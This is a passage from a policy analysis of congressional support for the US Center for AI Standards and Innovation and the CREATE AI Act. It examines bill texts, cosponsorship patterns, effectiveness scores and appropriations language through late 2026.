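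Some legislators, however, think the two subjects belong together. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* quotes Obernolte as calling the centre's evaluations "essential in creating a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators". He thinks existing agencies should regulate AI in their own fields, using tests supplied by CAISI. Someone who wants neither 50 sets of state rules nor a powerful new federal regulator needs a body like CAISI to make that approach credible. If that is his reasoning, his support for the centre should last as long as his opposition to heavier regulation, which makes it more reliable than support given as a concession in a bargain. But he might lose interest if Congress chose a strong regulator instead.

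The administration's support is harder to interpret. At the same hearing, Michael Kratsios agreed with Obernolte about codifying CAISI, but wanted it to focus on standards. That is closer to the Senate bill's mission than to the June draft's, and it is unclear whether he wants the law to protect the centre's research. The administration also wants preemption, so it has a reason to praise anything that might help a package pass.

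The draft would also have tied the centre to preemption through timing. Its section on CAISI would have expired three years after enactment, and the freeze on state laws was also to last three years. Supporters of the centre would have had to bargain for it again just as the fight over state laws resumed.

Combining research with regulation, as the draft does, could also cause problems. The centre would depend on companies to voluntarily give it access to their models, but it would also license the auditors who check those companies and refer problems to the attorney general. The draft would bar any government from using what a company shares with the centre to regulate that company, but a cautious company might still share less. A legislator could reasonably support the testing body in H.R. 9363 and oppose this one without being inconsistent.

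A bill that combines a safety institute with regulation can still pass. South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law, in force since January 2026, covers a safety research institute as well as duties on companies. But Korea has no state legislatures with their own AI laws, so its lawmakers never had to decide whether to override such laws, the question that has divided Congress.

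On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and would stop states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In her outline of 19 November, Trahan calls her plan to spare stronger state laws "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her revision would also add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

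Audits and incident reports could give public researchers much better evidence about how models fail, but they are not a public research programme. Their value to researchers would depend largely on who receives them. Under the June draft, that was CAISI's director. Trahan had not released her full text by 29 November. If she goes ahead without Obernolte, it will be worth checking whether her text names the same recipient and includes money for the work. If she keeps a well-funded centre in the bill even with the preemption clause weakened and the Republican cosponsor gone, that would be good evidence that she wants one for its own sake.

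Another proposal is at an even earlier stage. In November, Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, released an outline of a SAFE AI Act with Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. An outline lets sponsors collect comments before they commit to a body, a funding amount or a date, so it isn't yet evidence that they support any particular research programme.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

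Vedomosti reported in late November that the AI bill Obernolte hoped to pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Those figures match the June draft, not H.R. 9363. But the draft is nearly 270 pages long, according to FedScoop, and its sponsors released it to collect comments before introducing a bill. Passing it through both chambers in the 40 days between Vedomosti's report and the deadline would be close to impossible without attaching it to another bill.

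The annual defence bill is the obvious vehicle for CAISI's statute. Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version by mid-October. Negotiators then write the final text, and party leaders often add unrelated measures at that point. Some Republicans resisted adding CAISI's statute in 2024, but in 2026 the difficulty may be competition for attention. Lau and colleagues name four bills as candidates for the final text, and all four concern exports of AI chips to China, a subject that became urgent after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. Speaker Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions, while CAISI's statute had no comparable public push at the beginning of December.

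A provision for the centre could still get into the defence bill, because such additions often become public only when the final text does. That would be the strongest evidence so far that the centre has a capable champion, since many members compete for space in a defence bill, though we might never find out who the champion was. The negotiators' choice of text would also matter, because H.R. 9363 would bring a research and testing mandate, while the mission in the Senate bill would commit the government to little beyond voluntary best practices.

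Congress can legislate for the National Security Agency's AI Security Center, founded in 2023, through the annual authorization bill for the intelligence agencies. The House and Senate intelligence committees write this bill, which usually passes as part of the defence bill. A legislator on those committees can therefore strengthen government work on AI security every year without doing anything for CAISI, and could argue that the NSA's centre makes CAISI less necessary. Support for the NSA's centre is good evidence of concern about AI security, but it shouldn't count as support for a civilian research body that can publish its work.

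If the defence bill passes without CAISI, its supporters will have to start again in the 120th Congress, as they did after 2024. They will have friendlier committee chairs and four recent texts to draw on. The wording of their bills will be a better guide to their intentions than the number they introduce. For example, replacing "may" with "shall" in the clause on publication would cost the Treasury nothing, but the administration, which has just stopped the centre from publishing, would probably resist it. A sponsor who insisted on that change would show more commitment than one who asked for another $80 million and withdrew the request.

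## Repeat sponsors and bipartisan cosponsors

When a Congress ends, unpassed bills expire along with their lists of cosponsors, and a sponsor who reintroduces a bill has to ask every colleague to sign on again. Sponsors of AI bills had to do this in the 119th Congress, after Republicans had taken the White House and the Senate. We can therefore compare the names on the old bills with those on their successors to see who supported them again.

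The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act and Jay Obernolte's House bills would put CAISI or a similar centre into law. The other relevant bill, the CREATE AI Act, would give a permanent legal basis to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which provides university researchers and students with computing power, data and software. This would mainly support AI development, although academics who study safety need computing power too.

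### What a name on a bill costs

Members introduce well over 10,000 bills in a typical Congress, and only a few per cent become law. A sponsor's office has to settle on a text, usually with help from the chamber's lawyers, and then recruit colleagues. Cosponsoring is much easier, because a member's staff can arrange it with one email and a cosponsor has no further duties. Members may cosponsor as many bills as they like.

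Kessler and Krehbiel (1996), in *Dynamics of Cosponsorship*, examined when House members joined bills in 1993 and 1994, and concluded that the timing fitted messages to other legislators better than appeals to the public. Researchers had long assumed that members cosponsor bills mainly to have something to show voters. If Kessler and Krehbiel are right, a list of cosponsors should help colleagues decide whether to back a bill.

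In *Cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress*, Wilson and Young (1997) tested whether cosponsorship helps a bill succeed. They reasoned that a long list of cosponsors might show that a bill is popular, an ideologically mixed list might show that it is moderate, and a list that includes experts might show that it is sound. They found that cosponsorship had little effect on a bill's success, though it helped somewhat in getting attention at an early stage.

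Cosponsoring a bill does involve a promise to vote for it, however. In *Commitment and Consequences*, Bernhard and Sulkin (2013) studied House members who cosponsored a bill and then voted against it. Few did so, and those who did had more trouble getting colleagues to support their own bills afterwards. But a member can only break this promise if the bill comes to a vote. The bills on CAISI and the research resource have never reached the floor of either chamber, so cosponsors outside the committees have not had to vote on them.

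Reintroducing a failed bill is usually better evidence of commitment than introducing it the first time. The sponsor now knows how hard the bill is to pass, and the second launch will probably get less publicity, so a member who only wanted publicity has little reason to try again. But the text already exists, and some offices routinely refile their old bills in every Congress. Like other repeated acts of support, a reintroduction counts for more if circumstances have changed since the first attempt.

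Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026. They had worked together on AI since at least 2020, when their FUTURE of AI Act created a committee of outside experts to advise the government (Office of Sen. Todd Young, *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2026). They refiled the bill even though that committee has not met in public since Trump took office, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*.

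The sponsors also adapted the bill. Cantwell led it in 2024, when she chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and Young led it in 2026, when his party had the majority. Young's office said that the new version reflected Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding of CAISI". The new version keeps the centre, prizes, datasets and testbeds, so it is fair to call it the same measure. But the change suggests that the sponsors might accept a weaker safety mission to get a law passed.

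### How researchers score effectiveness

The best-known measure of what sponsors achieve is the Legislative Effectiveness Score, which Volden and Wiseman (2014) set out in *Legislative Effectiveness in the United States Congress*. They follow each member's bills through five stages: introduction, action in committee, action beyond committee, passage by the member's chamber, and enactment. They weight commemorative bills, such as those that name a post office, at 1, ordinary substantive bills at 5, and significant substantive bills at 10, judging significance by a bill's coverage in a yearly review of Congress.

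At each stage, they add up the weights of the member's bills and divide the sum by the total for the whole chamber. The score is then:

score = (N / 5) × the sum of the member's five shares

N is the number of members in the chamber, which makes the average score 1. Each stage counts equally, but far fewer bills reach the later stages, so each bill that reaches them adds more to the score.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a House of 435 members introduces 8,000 bills of equal weight. Committees act on 800 of them, 600 move beyond committee, 500 pass the House and 200 become law. N/5 is 87, so introducing a bill adds 87/8,000, or about 0.01, to the sponsor's score. If a committee acts on the bill, it adds another 0.11. A bill that becomes law adds 0.87 in total, about seven times as much as one that goes no further than committee action.

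The score therefore gives almost no credit for persistence. A member who files the same doomed bill in five Congresses gets about 0.01 each time. This is reasonable for a measure of results, but it means that a low score does not show a lack of commitment. The score also credits only the lead sponsor, so Cantwell gave up that credit when Young took over the bill. (A newer version of the score also counts bills whose text ends up inside other laws, which matters for small AI bills that have little chance of passing alone.)

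*The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking* (Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman, 2023) used these scores to study members of both chambers from 1973 to 2016. It calculated what share of the cosponsors on each member's bills came from the other party. Members with a larger share had higher effectiveness scores, whether they were in the majority or the minority, including in the more polarised recent Congresses. Members who cosponsored the other party's bills also attracted more cosponsors from that party to their own bills. The link between bipartisan cosponsors and effectiveness may not be wholly causal, because an uncontroversial bill will tend to attract both parties and also pass more easily. Even so, being able to recruit cosponsors from the other party probably improves a sponsor's chances of passing a bill.

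### Who came back

The table lists the members with the longest records on these bills. "Both" means that the member sponsored or cosponsored a version in each Congress, and the last column shows how many measures the member returned to.

| Member | Party | Committee seat | Testing centre in law | CREATE AI Act | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd Young | R | Senate Commerce | Both | Both | 2 |
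| Jay Obernolte | R | House Science; Energy and Commerce | Both | Both | 2 |
| Ted Lieu | D | House Judiciary | Both | Both | 2 |
| Maria Cantwell | D | Senate Commerce (senior Democrat) | Both | – | 1 |
| John Hickenlooper | D | Senate Commerce | Both | – | 1 |
| Marsha Blackburn | R | Senate Commerce | Both | – | 1 |
| Mike Rounds | R | Senate Appropriations | 118th | Both | 1 |
| Martin Heinrich | D | Senate Appropriations | – | Both | 1 |
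| Cory Booker | D | Senate Judiciary | – | Both | 1 |
| Don Beyer | D | House Ways and Means | – | Both | 1 |
| Valerie Foushee | D | House Science | 119th | Both | 1 |
| Scott Franklin | R | House Science; Appropriations | 119th | Both | 1 |
| Zoe Lofgren | D | House Science (senior Democrat) | – | 118th | 0 |

The table counts Lieu as returning, which is a judgement call. He and Obernolte sponsored the House's 2024 bill on the centre, according to Lucas's *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas at Full Committee Markup*. U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) does not list Lieu among the members who introduced that bill's successor, but his own American Leadership in AI Act also has a section on the centre. The counts for some House members may be too low, because AIP reports the cosponsors of the House bills on the centre by party and not by name.

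The return rates in the next table leave out members who had left the chamber by January 2025, since they could not return to a bill. The table also gives the share of each lead sponsor's cosponsors who came from the other party, the measure that Harbridge-Yong and her colleagues used.

| Measure | Lead sponsor, 118th and 119th | Cosponsors from the other party, 118th | Same, 119th | Return rate |
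|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREATE AI Act, Senate | Heinrich (D), both times | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act, Senate | Cantwell (D), then Young (R) | 4 of 8 | 2 of 3 | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| CREATE AI Act, House | Anna Eshoo (D), then Obernolte (R) | 12 of 68 (18%) | 26 of 34 (76%) | 19 of 55 (35%) |
| House bills on the centre | Obernolte (R), both times | 8 of 11 (73%) | 2 of 7 (29%) | – |

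The names for the Future of AI Innovation Act come from the lists at its introduction. Nine senators introduced it in 2024, according to U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). One of them, the independent Kyrsten Sinema, has since left the Senate. Two of the four remaining Republicans and two of the four remaining Democrats returned. Roger Wicker, Ben Ray Luján, Chuck Schumer and Rounds did not, but at least two of them remained interested in AI. Rounds returned to the CREATE AI Act, and Luján spent part of 2026 campaigning for a select committee.

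The House version of the CREATE AI Act gives us the largest sample. BillTrack50's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023) lists 69 sponsors, 57 of them Democrats, and LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) lists 35, 26 of them Democrats. Fourteen of the original 69 had left the House by January 2025, and 19 of the remaining 55 signed on to the 2025 bill.

Past cosponsorship evidently predicts future cosponsorship. Of the members who had signed in the 118th Congress, 35% signed the new bill in the 119th, compared with about 4% of other House members, including non-voting delegates. Earlier signers were therefore about eight times as likely to sign. Part of the reason may be that a sponsor's staff start with the old list when they look for new names, in which case some members returned because they were asked when others were not.

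Successors to the 14 departed members signed the new bill nearly as often as members who stayed, at 29% compared with 35%. The four successors who signed were Sam Liccardo (in Eshoo's old seat), Sarah McBride, Eugene Vindman and Laura Gillen, a Democrat who had defeated a Republican cosponsor of the first bill. Four seats are too few to prove much, but they suggest that a signature may reflect a district's universities and employers as much as a member's convictions. Lisa Blunt Rochester and Adam Schiff, also among the 14, moved to the Senate, but neither was among the four senators who introduced the Senate version in 2026.

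Republicans returned more often than Democrats. Six of the nine remaining Republicans signed the new House bill, compared with 13 of the 46 remaining Democrats. Obernolte led the bill, so he was bound to be one of the six. Excluding him, if party made no difference, at least five of the other eight Republicans would have returned by chance about 7% of the time. So the gap could be luck, or Obernolte may have found it easier to recruit from his own party.

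The share of cosponsors from outside the lead sponsor's party can rise sharply just because the lead sponsor changes. For the House version of the CREATE AI Act, it rose from 18% to 76% when a Republican replaced a Democrat as lead sponsor. Most of the bill's supporters were Democrats both times, and Republicans rose only from 17% to 26% of all its sponsors. Harbridge-Yong and her colleagues partly avoid this problem by combining all of a member's bills and accounting for which party has the majority.

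The House bills on the centre moved the other way. AIP's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists three Republican and eight Democratic cosponsors, whereas the 2026 bill had five Republicans and two Democrats. The institute was Biden's in 2024 and Trump's CAISI by 2026, so each party may have been more willing to cosponsor when its own president was in charge. But every Democrat who voted on the 2026 bill in the House Science Committee supported it, so the small number of Democratic cosponsors can't mean that they had turned against it.

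A legislator who doesn't cosponsor a bill may still support it, and senior committee members have better ways to help a bill than cosponsoring it. Lofgren cosponsored the first CREATE AI Act but is not listed as a cosponsor of the second. Yet as the senior Democrat on House Science, she welcomed the committee's approval of the second act and nine other bills in June 2026, and hoped the House would take them up before the end of the Congress, according to the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren.

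Amendments can be better evidence of a member's interests than cosponsorship. The House Science Committee's markup record shows that Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, persuaded the committee to add research on explainability and interpretability to the bill on CAISI. George Whitesides added a duty to assess trends in autonomous AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers. Both amendments address a particular safety problem, so they are harder to explain as a favour to the sponsor. Foushee has also cosponsored the CREATE AI Act in both Congresses. She is one of the more consistent supporters of public AI research in the House, although she is less well known for it than Obernolte or Lieu.

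### The CREATE AI Act as a test

Repeat sponsors and support from both parties have not been enough to pass the CREATE AI Act. Eshoo, a California Democrat, introduced it in July 2023 with Michael McCaul, Beyer and Obernolte, and Heinrich, Young, Booker and Rounds introduced it in the Senate, as MeriTalk (2023) reported. The research resource the bill would have established opened in January 2024 as a planned two-year pilot run by the National Science Foundation (NSF), according to Axios (2024). The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 31 July 2024 and the House Science Committee approved it on 11 September, but neither chamber voted on it before it expired.

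Eshoo then retired, and Trump revoked the executive order under which the pilot had begun. The pilot kept running, and Obernolte took over as the bill's lead House sponsor, reintroducing it with Beyer on 26 March 2025. All four senators followed about a year later, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. Support for the resource has therefore been durable, outlasting both its first House sponsor's time in office and a change of president.

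The bill also has industry support. Its supporters include the Information Technology Industry Council, the Business Software Alliance and, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026), the US branch of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026, but the bill had waited 15 months for that vote. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, by 17 September, neither it nor any of the other AI bills from the same markup had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

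House leaders can find time for AI bills when they want to. The September 2024 markup that included the CREATE AI Act also included the Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act, which would have NIST write guidance for small firms (Hendrix 2024, *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*). The committee approved both by voice vote, and both died that winter. But a new version of the small business bill easily passed the House in February 2026 (FedScoop, *NIST bill for small business AI assistance passes House*), four months before the committee voted on the new CREATE AI Act. Both bills had sponsors from each party, so bipartisanship can't explain the difference.

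Money is one likely explanation. Guidance from NIST costs little, while the federal task force that designed the research resource estimated in January 2023 that it would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or more than $400 million a year. The fiscal 2026 spending package gave the pilot $30 million, according to *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). A statute would give universities a strong argument for requesting the full version, and Republican leaders may not have wanted to invite that request when their president had proposed deep cuts to science.

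Another obstacle is that Obernolte and Lori Trahan included the research resource in their draft Great American AI Act, along with preemption of state laws. A single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split the draft up, but Obernolte said in September that the pieces could be recombined for a floor vote in December. The CREATE AI Act may therefore have to wait for an agreement on state laws, even though nobody on the committee opposed it.

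Passing AI bills in the Senate would be difficult even without preemption. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* predicts that they will need either bipartisan support or inclusion in must-pass legislation. The CREATE AI Act has bipartisan support but has never been included in a must-pass bill. Only four senators had signed on when it was reintroduced, so it may also lack a supporter willing to give up another priority for it.

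The bill's supporters also have little to lose from another year's delay. Companies that endorse it can buy their own computing power, so they don't depend on it. University researchers would benefit a great deal from the full resource, but they already have the pilot, and people usually fight harder to keep something than to get more of it. When patients and hospitals lobbied for the National Institutes of Health, they were defending grants they already received. The CREATE AI Act offers most of its beneficiaries something they have never had, so few will punish a legislator who lets it stall.

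Endorsements from AI developers have not been enough to pass a bill on the centre either. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI backed the 2024 House bill, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), but the bill died four months after it was introduced.

The CREATE AI Act had still not become law in late November 2026, when, according to Vedomosti, Obernolte told reporters that negotiators had made significant progress on the wider AI bill. If the act misses the deadline of 3 January 2027, it will die for a second time, and its sponsors will have to start a third list of cosponsors. The pilot has three times CAISI's budget, although Congress has never passed a law establishing either. The pilot's money comes from the appropriators, who have so far done more to keep it running than the 69 sponsors of the original House bill.

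## Appropriations and committee report language

CAISI has operated for three years without a statute of its own because Congress's appropriators have kept giving NIST money for it. Of the 13 members with the longest records on AI bills, only Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Scott Franklin are appropriators. Appropriators' support is easy to miss because it often consists of a sentence or two in a long committee report, without the name of the member who requested it.

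### From the president's request to the money spent

A federal agency works on several budgets at once. In June 2026, for example, NIST was spending its 2026 money, following Congress's work on the 2027 budget and preparing its request for 2028 (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). Each budget goes through seven stages, and a legislator can help a programme at any of them.

| Stage | Who decides | What a champion can do | What outsiders can see |
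|---|---|---|---|
| Budget request | NIST, the Commerce Department, the White House budget office | Press officials for a higher figure | The published request |
| Member requests | Each member | Ask a subcommittee for a sum or a passage of report language | Mostly requests for local projects |
| Subcommittee bill | The subcommittee's chair | Bargain with the chair, or be the chair | The text |
| Committee report | Chairs and their staff | Add, strengthen or remove a passage | The wording, but not who asked for it |
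| Final explanatory statement | Senior appropriators of both chambers | Keep the passage, or raise the sum | The wording |
| Spending plan | NIST, the department, the White House budget office | Demand the plan, and object to it | Often nothing |
| Spending | The same officials | Ask what the agency has spent | Later budget documents |

Members submit their requests each spring. A request for CAISI's funding takes little effort, because staff can draft it and a member may file dozens. Subcommittees often ask members to rank their requests, and a high ranking would be much better evidence of commitment, but these lists are rarely public. The exception is requests for earmarks, which are grants to named local recipients, where members have to disclose who would get the money.

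The subcommittee's chair has a fixed total to divide. The bill that funds NIST also funds NASA, the FBI, the census and the weather service, so an extra dollar for CAISI has to come from one of them. An authorization doesn't reduce funding for anything else, so a sum in a spending bill is better evidence of support than the same sum in an authorization. But $10 million takes little from other programs, since it is only about 0.013% of the $78 billion bill for fiscal 2026.

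A member can quietly support AI testing by getting a sentence about it into a committee report through a "manager's amendment", which bundles small changes that the two parties have settled beforehand. The member doesn't have to give a speech or ask for a separate vote on the sentence. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee adopted a manager's amendment by Hal Rogers, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Commerce, Justice, Science subcommittee, according to the committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). It changed both the bill and the report, and passed by voice vote.

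### How far the words bind an agency

The Supreme Court considered the legal force of report language in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). The Indian Health Service had run a programme for disabled Native American children in the Southwest, paying for it from a large general appropriation. Officials had described the programme to Congress at budget hearings, but no spending law mentioned it. In 1985 the agency ended the programme's clinical services so its staff could advise health workers nationwide, and children who had been eligible for treatment sued.

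The Court unanimously held that judges could not review the decision. When Congress provides a lump sum without restricting its use in the law itself, the agency may divide the money as it sees fit among the purposes the law allows. Statements in committee reports about how to spend the money do not legally bind the agency. The Court added that an agency that ignores Congress's expectations may face grave political consequences, but left those to Congress.

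CAISI is in much the same position as that programme. Congress gives NIST a lump sum for research and services, and CAISI's share appears in the explanatory statement. If NIST gave the centre nothing, its supporters would probably have no legal case.

Congress can avoid this problem by putting the restriction in the law. The Senate's draft bill for fiscal 2027 (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026) reserves at least $16.4 million in its text for trade enforcement against China. It also requires the Commerce Department to follow the amounts for economic development grants in a table in the explanatory statement, which would make that table binding.

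The next table ranks five common wordings by how little an agency must do to comply. Its examples come from that draft, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (Senate Report 119-44, 2025), and the final explanatory statement for fiscal 2026, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

| Wording | Least the agency can do | Example |
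|---|---|---|
| "Encourages" | Nothing | Prepare to test the most capable models before release (Senate report) |
| "Up to" a sum | Nothing, though it now has approval to spend | $10 million for CAISI (final statement) |
| "Directs" | Some work, at any cost it chooses | Prioritise tests for catastrophic harm (Senate report) |
| "No less than" a sum, in the statement | Spend that sum | $55 million for NIST's AI work (final statement) |
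| "Not less than" a sum, in the law | Spend that sum, as a legal duty | $16.4 million for trade enforcement (Senate draft) |

Agencies usually follow even nonbinding report language, because the same committees will write their next budget and can penalize them for not cooperating. The fiscal 2025 spending law, for example, required agencies to submit spending plans, but the Commerce Department, NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) sent nothing substantive. In its report the following July, the Senate Appropriations Committee said it had therefore reduced their authority to transfer money between accounts.

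The committees also control changes that agencies make during the year. The Senate's bill for fiscal 2026 required an agency to give 30 days' notice before moving more than $500,000 or 5% of a programme's money, whichever was less. For a centre with $10 million, both limits are $500,000. The final agreement also barred agencies from relocating offices or employees without congressional approval, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. A legislator defending CAISI could therefore ask whether the reported transfer of three senior officials to the White House needed that approval. Temporarily assigning a few staff elsewhere may not count as a relocation, but the department would at least have to explain the transfer.

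These pressures work best on career officials who expect to face the same appropriators for years. They work less well when the White House budget office is holding back the money, since NIST can't release it.

### A direction on catastrophic harm

Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, submitted Senate Report 119-44 on 17 July 2025, six weeks after the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The report's passage on CAISI still had the heading "AI Safety Testing and Evaluations". It provided $6 million for CAISI and kept NIST's other AI research at its fiscal 2024 level.

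In the same passage, the committee directed NIST to prioritise testing for AI capabilities "with the potential to cause large-scale catastrophic harm" and named cybersecurity, biosecurity and nuclear security as areas of concern. Under the coding rule for texts, the passage gets four yeses because it specifies a function, a body, an amount and a year. It is also closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers than the text of H.R. 9363, the House bill on CAISI.

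The committee's direction to "prioritise" is hard to check, because NIST could comply by reordering a list of projects. It would be easier to check whether NIST had built the capacity to test the most capable models before their release, but the committee only encouraged NIST to do that. The committee also did not reserve the $6 million for catastrophic risks, since the money was for "AI research, standards, and testing" in general.

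In a separate paragraph, the committee told NIST to assess models from foreign adversaries, especially China, and to publish regular unclassified assessments of global AI capabilities and the security risks. Outsiders can check whether NIST follows this direction. By convention, such directions stand unless the final explanatory statement contradicts them, so this one probably still applied in June 2026. That month, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Under *Lincoln v. Vigil*, nobody could sue to enforce the direction. An appropriator who demanded the missing publications, and held back something the department wanted until they appeared, would be showing support at some sacrifice.

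The passage was also a small part of a long report. The $6 million was about 0.6% of NIST's research account, and less than the $7 million that the committee recommended for NIST's work on removing and using carbon dioxide. Another passage funded research on pyrrhotite, a mineral that makes concrete foundations crack. We can guess that it came from Chris Murphy, a committee member from Connecticut, where many of the damaged houses are. Catastrophic AI harm is not tied to a particular state in this way, so it is much harder to guess who wanted the AI passage. Rounds and Heinrich are plausible candidates, given their other work on AI, but a staff member may have written it without a request from either.

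Appropriations staff also reuse old text. The sentence that introduces AI as a priority for NIST in the 2025 report appears word for word in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. A repeated passage may show only that nobody deleted it. But in July 2025 a Republican chair had an obvious reason to delete the word "safety", since his party's administration had just done so elsewhere. He left it in, which suggests at least that he didn't mind it.

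We can't learn anything about CAISI from the committee's vote on the bill, because the dispute was over the location of the FBI's headquarters. Axios (2025) reported that an initial vote of 21 to 6 had been largely bipartisan. Then Chris Van Hollen, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, won an amendment to stop the administration from moving the headquarters anywhere except Greenbelt, in his state of Maryland, and senators on both sides switched their votes. The next week the committee removed the amendment by 15 to 14, and senators switched again. The final vote was 19 to 10, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Committee Approves FY 2026 Commerce, Justice, and Science Appropriations Bill* (2025).

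### The centre's funding since 2024

Congress has always provided about $10 million a year for CAISI. A dash in the table marks a stage with no confirmed figure for the centre.

| Fiscal year | President's request | House committee | Senate committee | Final law and statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None; institute not yet founded | None; bill written earlier | None; bill written earlier | $10 million |
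| 2025 | – | – | – | Stopgap for the whole year, with no new instructions |
| 2026 | – | – | $6 million | Up to $10 million |
| 2027 | $28 million | – | – | Undecided; stopgap until 11 December 2026 |

The negotiators on the fiscal 2026 bill raised the Senate's figure for CAISI by two-thirds but weakened the wording from "provides" to "up to". In principle, CAISI's supporters could have been better off with the Senate's lower figure and firmer wording.

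Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which CAISI can receive at most $10 million. At least $45 million must therefore go to other AI work, and NIST could spend the full $55 million there and give CAISI nothing. Someone in the negotiations evidently wanted to guarantee NIST's established AI research and was content to leave CAISI's share to the administration.

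The two phrases are easy to confuse. MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* described the larger sum as "up to $55 million", which turns the minimum into a maximum. His organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, made this mistake even though it had lobbied for the money, so other accounts of CAISI's funding also need checking against the original wording.

The centre's actual spending is less certain. NIST requested an increase for fiscal 2027 from a starting point of $11.0 million, slightly above the $10 million maximum. It didn't explain the difference, which could come from rounding, other NIST funds or a different way of counting. Still, the figure suggests that the centre was getting roughly what Congress allowed.

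### CAISI and the rejected cuts to NIST

Supporters of CAISI sometimes cite Congress's refusal to cut NIST as evidence that the centre has defenders. For fiscal 2026 the administration had asked for a cut of $325 million, or 28%, and justified it partly by objecting to a "radical climate agenda" in educational materials that NIST had funded, MeriTalk reported. Research and standards work would have lost $150 million, according to the *Bill Summary* by the Senate Appropriations Committee's Democrats. The remaining $175 million equalled the budget of the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centres that advises small manufacturers in every state.

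Congress instead increased NIST's budget by 60%, from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion. But very little of the increase went to NIST's own work, according to Gates and Szakal's breakdown.

| Millions of dollars | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programmes | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Manufacturing Extension Partnership | 175.0 | 175.0 | 0 | 175.0 |
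| Manufacturing USA institutes | 37.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| Repairs and maintenance | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Earmarks for outside projects | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

Earmarks account for 96% of the $690 million increase. The 2025 budget had no earmarks because Congress had passed a stopgap for the whole year. Most of the rest went to repairs. Money for the laboratory programmes, which include CAISI, fell by $13 million.

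CAISI kept its $10 million while NIST's laboratories as a whole lost 1.6%, and the final statement named it separately, which most small units can't count on. This is some evidence that appropriators wanted to fund CAISI specifically. However, $10 million was also the figure from fiscal 2024, and negotiators who are short of time often reuse an old number.

Congress was also rejecting cuts almost everywhere else. The administration had wanted to cut the NSF's budget by 57% and NASA's by 24%. According to MeriTalk, the final bill cut them by about 4% and 2%. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reported that both parties celebrated the agreement, the Democrats for resisting the president and the Republicans for supporting his agenda. The House passed the three-bill package 397 to 28, and the Senate passed it 82 to 15. With Congress so unwilling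 to make large cuts, CAISI would probably have kept its money even if none of those members had heard of it.

The administration also showed no sign of trying to close CAISI. For fiscal 2027 it requested $28 million for the centre, two and a half times the $11 million starting point, while proposing to cut the laboratory programmes by 14%. Gates and Szakal say that CAISI would use the money to speed up AI innovation and the worldwide adoption of American AI, and to lead testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats. A Republican appropriator who votes for this increase may simply be supporting the president.

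The clearest evidence about constituencies in this budget comes from the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which has a centre in every appropriator's state. The president requested no money for it, but in May 2026 the House committee funded it in full, at $175 million. The committee gave NIST's laboratories, whose scientists work mostly at two campuses in Maryland and Colorado, $3.8 million less than the president requested.

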